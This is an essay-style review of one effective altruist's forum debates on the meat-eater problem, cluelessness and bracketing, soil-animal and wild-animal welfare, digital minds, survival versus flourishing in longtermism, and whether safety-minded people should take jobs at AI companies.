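
Effective altruists call Malde's worry about animals the meat-eater problem. People who survive malaria go on to eat meat, and people who become richer usually eat more of it. The suffering of the extra farmed animals could outweigh the good done for the people.

In October 2024 the forum held a debate week on whether to fund animal welfare or global health. One participant argued that cluelessness didn't favor either cause, since it affects every cause. Malde disagreed. He thought nearly all global health projects increase animal consumption by saving human lives, and that this harm is hard to weigh against the benefit. He thought animal welfare projects don't have this problem.

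The participant replied that the meat-eater problem isn't a case of cluelessness. Researchers can estimate how much more meat people will eat if they live longer or earn more, and then argue about how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a person's. The answer may be very uncertain, but we know which numbers it depends on. Malde conceded the point but said the bigger issue was that we don't know whether saving lives makes future populations larger or smaller, so we can't assess the effects on animals or the climate.

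But if saving lives might shrink the population, it might also reduce the number of farmed animals. Malde can't use the meat-eater problem as evidence that global health work does harm while also saying that nobody knows whether saving lives will raise or lower the population. He can still say that both possibilities leave him unsure whether the work does harm.

Research has made some progress on the population question. In 2025, commenting as JackM, Malde quoted a literature review which concluded that the effect of saving lives on births varies by place, mainly with the fertility rate, and that averting a death rarely causes a net drop in population. Where women have about two children or fewer, family size is largely a conscious choice. Parents there who want two children may stop at two if neither dies, so saving a child's life may hardly change the population. Where fertility is high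 and people plan less, saving a life is more likely to increase the population.

According to this review, saving one life adds between zero and one person to the population in most cases, which is much less uncertain than Malde suggested in 2024. This finding also makes the meat-eater problem harder to dismiss for malaria charities, which do much of their work in high-fertility countries. It doesn't show how those extra people would affect the climate or economic growth over several centuries.

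The effects on animals are even less clear if we count those that live in the soil. Vasco Grilo has argued that ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes are so numerous that their welfare can dominate comparisons between charities. Grilo estimates that the extra farmland needed to feed more people reduces the total time soil animals spend alive. If their lives are bad, saving human lives helps them, so the growth in farming that counts against global health in the meat-eater problem is a benefit here. On that assumption, Grilo calculated that GiveWell's top charities help soil animals 2.65 times as cost-effectively as buying beef.

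Malde thought it reasonable to claim that soil animals could dominate the calculations, and defended Grilo's work against a dismissive commenter. But he doubted that saving human lives would be the best way to reduce wild animals' suffering, and Grilo agreed. Malde's main objection was that the conclusion depends entirely on whether soil animals have good or bad lives, and that Grilo had relied on guesses about this from Gemini, Google's AI model. Malde wondered whether we are clueless about it.

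Grilo answered that we have more than zero evidence. The uncertainty is so large that the chance of any project being beneficial is close to 50%, but it would be a "huge coincidence" if soil animals' lives were exactly neutral. Grilo guessed that they are negative regardless of Gemini's output, and a recent post had estimated their welfare at −25% of that of a fully happy animal. In 2018, Karolina Sarek, Joey Savoie and David Moss estimated −42% for wild bugs. Grilo is following the 2023 advice of Malde's critic to make a best guess and act on it. But if the true figure is +25%, the soil animals become a reason against saving human lives. Campaigns that reduce meat-eating can also change how much land people farm, so animal welfare work doesn't avoid this problem as easily as Malde suggested during the debate week.

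### Setting aside what we can't judge

If all these effects leave us clueless, we could perhaps base our decisions on the ones we can judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea, and Clifton explained it in a forum post of the same name that September.

The theory represents a person's beliefs with a range of probabilities. In the example with +100 and −100, a donor might accept any probability from 40% to 60% for the good outcome, so the donation's expected value runs from −19 to +21. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Giving has a higher expected value than doing nothing at some of these probabilities and a lower one at others, so the donor is clueless about which to choose.

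Under bracketing, a donor looks for the largest group of affected people whose total welfare the donor can still compare between options. Clifton took an example from Mogensen, in which a donor can give either to AMF or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to sick children. Counting only the children who would otherwise catch malaria and the child who would receive a wish, the donor knows that AMF does more good. If including anyone else, such as people who will live in a century, would leave the donor clueless again, the donor leaves everyone else out of the comparison and gives to AMF.

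Sometimes there are several such groups, and bracketing favors an action only if it is better for all of them. Eating fewer animals may be better for farmed animals but worse for wild ones, in which case bracketing gives no answer. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness* showed how easily this could happen with a campaign to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter. If an animal's capacity for welfare rises with the square root of its number of neurons, stunning gains 0.136 quality-adjusted life years per kilogram of shrimp, while replacing a kilogram of farmed shrimp with farmed fish changes the welfare of soil animals by 364 quality-adjusted life years. The effect on soil animals is therefore larger than the effect on the shrimp if stunning raises prices enough for buyers to replace more than 0.0374% of their shrimp with fish.

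Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. One of the theory's test cases involves two people, and the donor can only sometimes judge the effects on the second. For the first person, A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, while the effects on the second person are unclear in both comparisons. But between C and A, the effects on both people are clear enough to add up, and C is better by 6 to 8. Kollin and colleagues think people can still choose sensibly in such cases.

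Malde thought the proposal dealt with cluelessness "by ignoring that it exists". It recommends acting on the only line we can read of the omniscient being's analysis, which he had refused to do in 2021. He thought it would be better to look for projects we aren't clueless about, and suggested raising the moral status of digital minds as one. Clifton answered that the theory assumes there are no such projects.

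Malde argued that to ignore far-future effects, someone must either reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, or care less about people because they live later. He would need very low confidence in consequentialism to ignore a future so vast, and he wouldn't care less about later people because "utility is utility regardless of who enjoys it or when".

Anthony DiGiovanni, who also co-wrote the paper, had mixed feelings about this. He granted that bracketing isn't orthodox consequentialism, since it gives zero weight to effects that aren't known to be equal, and he trusted it less than standard non-consequentialist views for that reason. But bracketing still bases choices only on consequences, and it sets people aside because the evidence about them favors neither action, not because of when they live. This answers Malde's charge of partiality, since bracketing can exclude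 a neighbor while counting a distant descendant. Malde's other worry remains, that a donor may be ignoring most of the donation's effects.

DiGiovanni went further, arguing that unintended effects, good or bad, dominate every project's total impact by default, and that anyone who thinks a particular project is an exception should explain why in much more detail. Malde gave some reasons for his digital minds example, but said that if we are helplessly clueless about everything, altruism is doomed "and we should just go and enjoy ourselves". That conclusion is unwelcome, but its being unwelcome isn't evidence that DiGiovanni is wrong.

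In the same thread, a commenter noted that AI might soon kill the people who receive bed nets, so a donor can't set AI risk aside as a far-future problem. Another participant replied that this matters only if some known project lowers the risk in expectation, and doubted that any does. They argued that whether a project prevents or causes an AI catastrophe depends on unfamiliar processes that we have little evidence about, so we can't rely much on our intuitions about it. Even if some project did lower the risk, they expected the best animal welfare work to do more good with the far future left out of the calculation.

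The argument for making best guesses anyway is that people learn from them. Those who try a project and watch what happens may become less clueless, which might never happen if they set the whole subject aside. This is a good reason to prefer AI safety work that gives early feedback, but the argument is weaker for projects that mainly affect whether a catastrophe happens decades from now.

The forum later held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on the dispute, with prizes for comments on DiGiovanni's arguments. In a related exchange, a participant asked for the clearest example of a project that had looked definitely good until a new consideration made it look definitely bad. One candidate was early efforts to warn people about AI risk, but the participant didn't accept it, guessing that most of the people involved had known from the start that the warnings might do more harm than good.

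## Should long-term work aim at survival, or at the welfare of animals and digital minds?

Greaves and MacAskill based their 2019 case for longtermism on the vast number of people who may live in the future, and didn't mention animals. Malde called this a nitpick in 2021, but it matters a lot for choosing what to work on. If only people count, and most of them will have good lives, then survival is clearly worth securing. But a long future might contain more suffering than happiness if animals and any computers that can feel also count.

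### Animals in the long run

In *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, Malde offered two explanations for the omission. Greaves and MacAskill may have wanted to keep their argument conservative for other philosophers, or they may have expected the future to contain few animals. He thought farmed animals might indeed disappear, because cultivated meat, grown from cells, could make them redundant. But wild animals vastly outnumber people, and he expected them to be around for a very long time.

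Longtermists need an attractor state to help animals lastingly, as they do to help people. Malde's example was a future constitution that either protects animals or doesn't, and then stays in force for a very long time. Such protections probably require many people to care about animals first, so he took up Tobias Baumann's proposal to expand the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously. Cultivated meat might also help, since people who no longer eat animals may find it easier to care about them. Malde admitted that this was fairly speculative and that he didn't know how tractable moral circle expansion was.

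*Longtermism and animal advocacy* defends moral circle expansion as a plausible priority but notes that its value depends on whether society locks in its values or lets them keep drifting. Longtermists who favor work on farmed animals often hope that concern for these animals will spread to other beings, such as artificial minds. In *On the longtermist case for working on farmed animals*, MichaelA (2021) questioned whether it would.

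Malde also suggested that it might be better if animals died out. Factory-farmed animals clearly suffer a lot, and some people argue that wild animals' lives contain far more suffering than pleasure. Cultivated meat could end animal farming, and mass sterilization could in theory end wild populations. Even if some animals have good lives, Malde thought it might be safer to let them go extinct and use the space and resources for beings with a greater capacity for welfare. He recognized that the side effects were uncertain. He also thought ending animal populations was less urgent than reducing existential risk because people could do it at any time, though it would be harder once they had taken animals to other planets.

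One commenter thought advocates had too quickly become confident that wild animals' lives are bad. Brian Tomasik, an early and influential writer on the subject, gives special moral weight to suffering, so the first arguments focused on it. The commenter had no firm view and thought that improving wild animals' lives, or even increasing their numbers, was as plausible a goal as extinction. This uncertainty is a problem for Malde's appeal to safety, because extinction is permanent. If people can bring it about at any time, they lose little by first finding out whether the animals' lives are bad.

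The same commenter wanted Malde to consider digital minds, which are possible future computer systems with experiences that can go well or badly for them. These might vastly outnumber wild animals, especially if people settle space without bringing animals along. In a model from *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?*, animals at their present numbers dominate total welfare even when each animal's welfare is given much less weight. But MacAskill later calculated that the Sun produces two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and he expects over a billion digital beings for every wild animal in the solar system. The energy figure shows only how many digital beings there could be, but if someone builds them, wild animals may be a tiny part of the future.

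### A single chance to influence the outcome

Digital minds became more important to Malde's argument in November 2023, when he was looking for long-term work that could withstand the CURVE sequence's criticisms. The effects of such work must be persistent and contingent, and he suggested two future events that might make such effects possible.

The first is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Whoever builds it might gain enough power to lock in society's values permanently, so Malde would prefer the United States to build it before a totalitarian state does. The second is the creation of artificial sentience. Digital minds might multiply quickly and remain indefinitely at whatever level of welfare their makers first gave them. If people took their moral status seriously beforehand, the makers might choose a better level.

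Malde thought contingency is easy to achieve with one-time events, because nobody can do the same thing later. But other people may be trying to influence the event at the same time. If each of three teams would have persuaded a company to treat its digital minds well without the others, no single team made much difference, even if the good treatment lasts forever.

Malde himself also objected that securing a better future may be somewhat in vain "if we are just going to go extinct eventually anyway". Suppose AGI goes well and makes every later century a tenth better. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 in 6 per century, getting through this century is worth six centuries of value, so the improvement adds only 0.6 centuries of value. If the risk falls to 0.1%, the improvement adds 100 centuries of value. The value of improving the future therefore depends on low later risk, just as the value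 of preventing extinction does. Digital minds might be an exception, since Malde thought they could outlive humanity.

In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi made a similar case in *Against Maxipok*. "Maxipok" is Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following it makes sense only if nearly all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think in-between futures are likely, for example if groups with different values divide up space. They also think AGI could permanently enforce early decisions about values and institutions, including decisions that fall well short of a catastrophe.

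### The debate-week vote

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* ran from March 17 to 23, 2025. Users voted on whether, on the margin, "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ..." than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" meant that the vote was about which of the two the next talented person or funder with no preference between them should support.

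Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, defined "our" to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If conscious AI systems killed every human and then lived well, that wouldn't count as extinction. A permanent dictatorship wouldn't either, so preventing one counted as improving a future in which we survive. Much of AI safety therefore fell on that side of the debate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, for instance, disagreed with the debate statement but held that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention.

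Malde voted "36% disagree" on March 17 and said he could easily change his mind. His comment in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) starts from the claim that digital minds' experiences dominate any calculation about the far future. Extinction would prevent both happy and suffering digital minds from ever existing. Malde saw reasons to expect either kind, because people may create digital minds to use them, and treat them badly, but people have also extended moral concern to more groups over time. He couldn't tell which side was stronger, so he put the expected value of reducing extinction risk close to zero. Raising the moral status of digital minds, understanding consciousness better, improving society's values and making AI go well all seemed robustly good to him.

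Malde treats survival as worth roughly nothing because he can't tell whether it leads to enormous good or enormous harm. This is hard to reconcile with his view of bed nets, where he refused to assume that large effects in opposite directions cancel out. If a happy digital future is worth +100 and a miserable one −100, survival is worth +10 when the happy future has a 55% chance and −10 when it has a 45% chance. By his own standard, Malde should say he is clueless about the value of preventing extinction. He would still have a reason to prefer work on digital minds' welfare if he is right that its effects are easier to judge.

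### Would useful minds be happy?

Dylan Richardson agreed that digital minds dominate the far future but didn't see why being used by people should make them suffer. A maximally useful mind might feel "utter bliss at being useful". Richardson also thought that animals feel more pleasure than suffering from moment to moment. Where wild animals' lives are bad overall, Richardson blamed parasites and painful deaths, which would have no equivalent for digital minds.

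Malde answered that factory farmers don't set out to hurt animals, but the way they use them causes tremendous suffering. He thought slavery might be a better comparison, because people may deny digital minds their freedom to keep them useful. Richardson replied that animals and slaves are badly suited to what their owners want from them, since hens don't thrive in crowded sheds and slaves don't want to be slaves. Richardson argued that engineers could design a digital worker to be willing from the start, and that a company would be wasting money if it had to force its machines to work.

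Malde wasn't convinced that happier machines would be more productive. Companies get more out of AI by adding computing power and data and by improving algorithms, and none of these obviously makes a machine happier. He suggested that success might cause happiness instead, in which case a system given an impossible problem might suffer. He added that we don't understand consciousness well enough to know whether we are making a machine happy, or whether it is conscious at all.

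By March 22 Richardson had accepted much of this, including that people might create conscious machines by accident, but still thought a digital mind's experience would depend largely on its many smaller goals, so one impossible task needn't mean unending suffering. Richardson finally estimated that suffering minds are at least half as likely as generally happy ones. If they are exactly half as likely, and their suffering is as intense as the others' happiness, survival is worth about +33 on the scale above, which is a strong case for preventing extinction.

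Richardson's argument from design gives good reason to think companies would want machines that work willingly. But a company can only design for what it can measure, and a machine's output is far easier to measure than its feelings. A machine could work willingly and still suffer, and its makers would have no commercial reason to notice.

### Survival or flourishing?

*Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, August 2025) introduced a series of essays from the research organization Forethought. The series uses a simple model in which the value of the future is S × F. S is the probability of surviving this century without losing nearly all the future's value, and F is how good the future would be if we do survive, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

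MacAskill's illustration sets the chance of survival (S) at 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) at 10% of the best achievable, which makes the future worth 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second problem is therefore 36 times as large, though this doesn't show that a dollar spent on it does 36 times as much good. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill thinks work on flourishing is larger in scale and more neglected than work on survival but probably less tractable, and he gives the two roughly similar priority.

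In an August 5 comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, Malde welcomed the argument and added that survival is good only if the future is good. The future might not be good if wild animals go on suffering or if people create miserable digital minds. A better future is good by definition, so he considered flourishing the more robust goal.

Ben West replied that this is much more complicated in practice. He said that giving digital beings legal rights might protect them from harm, but they could outnumber humans so heavily that humans would immediately lose power. West found it hard to think of any project that would robustly improve the future, and thought preventing extinction was one of the most robust options. Malde answered that many people would count a world full of happy digital beings as flourishing even if humans had lost control of it. He quoted Peter Singer,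 who once told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would side with invading aliens if they would be happier on Earth than humans.

David Mathers found Singer's answer chilling. Malde then explained that he considers utilitarianism the best moral theory but gives other theories some weight, and would need to be very confident of a large benefit before supporting anything that looked like an atrocity. He thought such confidence would be almost impossible to reach in practice. He later commented that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, for instance because AI systems may have no welfare or may have bad lives.

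This exchange supports West more than Malde. Malde compares goals, and a better future is good by definition. But altruists who share that goal can still disagree about whether a particular project, such as AI rights, would achieve it, and West is comparing projects. MacAskill accepted Malde's main point but conceded to West that any particular project to promote flourishing might be "very non-robust".

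Several debate-week voters had made the same complaint. Tremlett noted that visions of the future from a century ago, including ones he would have accepted then, would probably seem bad today. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving future value is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, because long-term trajectories are complex and there is little evidence about how to shape them. MacAskill answers that AI safety and engineered pandemics also looked intractable a decade ago, and became tractable because people worked on them.

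### Does survival mean more than this century?

Malde also questioned what MacAskill meant by survival. On August 6 he argued that the real target is existential security, which is much harder to achieve than getting through this century. He concluded that humanity may be further from the "ceiling" on survival than MacAskill's 80% implies. This changes the comparison a great deal, because if the chance of reaching lasting security is 20% and F is still 10%, flourishing is only 2.25 times as large a problem as survival.

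MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries reduces the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally. If humanity will probably die out in 500 years, saving it now gains less, but so does improving its institutions. The comparison therefore stays the same unless people can change the later risk. If they can, MacAskill thought the best methods, such as making human decisions wiser and more competent, would look more like work on flourishing. If Michael Dickens is right that a superintelligent AI could provide existential security, much of the work consists of getting one transition right, including who controls the AI afterwards.

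Another commenter suggested that a world which only narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably badly run, so its future may be poor. Malde thought a world that had reached lasting security would have better prospects, because reaching it should require a lot of coordination. But he acknowledged that a government could also achieve security through mass surveillance, and concluded that how a world becomes secure matters. He favored an approach that leaves options open, as does MacAskill, who uses the term "viatopia" for a state in which risk is low and society can still work out what a good future would be.

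### Should safety-minded people work for AI companies?

In 2025, forum users debated whether 80,000 Hours should list jobs at AI companies such as OpenAI on its job board. Malde, posting as JackM, defended the listings, arguing that the companies would fill these jobs regardless, so it was better for people who worry about safety to have them. He thought a person could do tremendous good at OpenAI, but also tremendous harm.

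Geoffrey Miller called it deeply unethical to advertise work on superintelligent AI, because its benefits were speculative while thousands of serious people had studied the danger. Malde shared the concern about extinction but believed alignment was possible. He thought the most promising proposals use advanced AI to help oversee and interpret other systems, so that each aligned generation helps align the next. Stopping AI altogether would also give up benefits that could extend to global health and animal welfare.

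Safe AI might well speed up medical research, but its effect on animals depends on whose wishes it follows. One debate-week voter, MatthewDahlhausen, thought an AI that reflected humanity's current collective choices would do more harm than good, and wanted factory farming to end first. Such an AI might make factory farming cheaper. Malde's interest in moral circle expansion gives him a reason to worry about this.

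Jason's objection was about honesty. 80,000 Hours described the listings on its job board as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, so readers would assume that the jobs themselves did good. If the real reason for taking one was to keep out somebody worse, 80,000 Hours would have to say so very clearly, and Jason doubted that it could do that on a public job board. He compared this to advertising prison guard jobs as a way to advance social justice while thinking prisons are deplorable.

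Malde's argument that the jobs will be filled anyway doesn't address Jason's question about what applicants should know. It also implies a limit on how much good an applicant can do, since their impact is only the difference between what they would do in the job and what the next candidate would do. That difference could be large for someone who decides whether to release a dangerous model, but it is probably small for an engineer with no say over safety. Such an engineer may also speed up the company's work by being better than the next candidate.

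### Malde's priorities in 2026

By 2026 Malde considered AI the most important thing to think about. He worried that many committed effective altruists had settled on preventing extinction from AI as the overwhelming priority, and he doubted that the community had thought deeply enough about what else a good transition to superintelligence requires. He sympathized with MacAskill's view that, on the margin, flourishing may matter at least as much as survival. He was most interested in AI rights, research on how to choose among causes, and the danger that AI will concentrate power.
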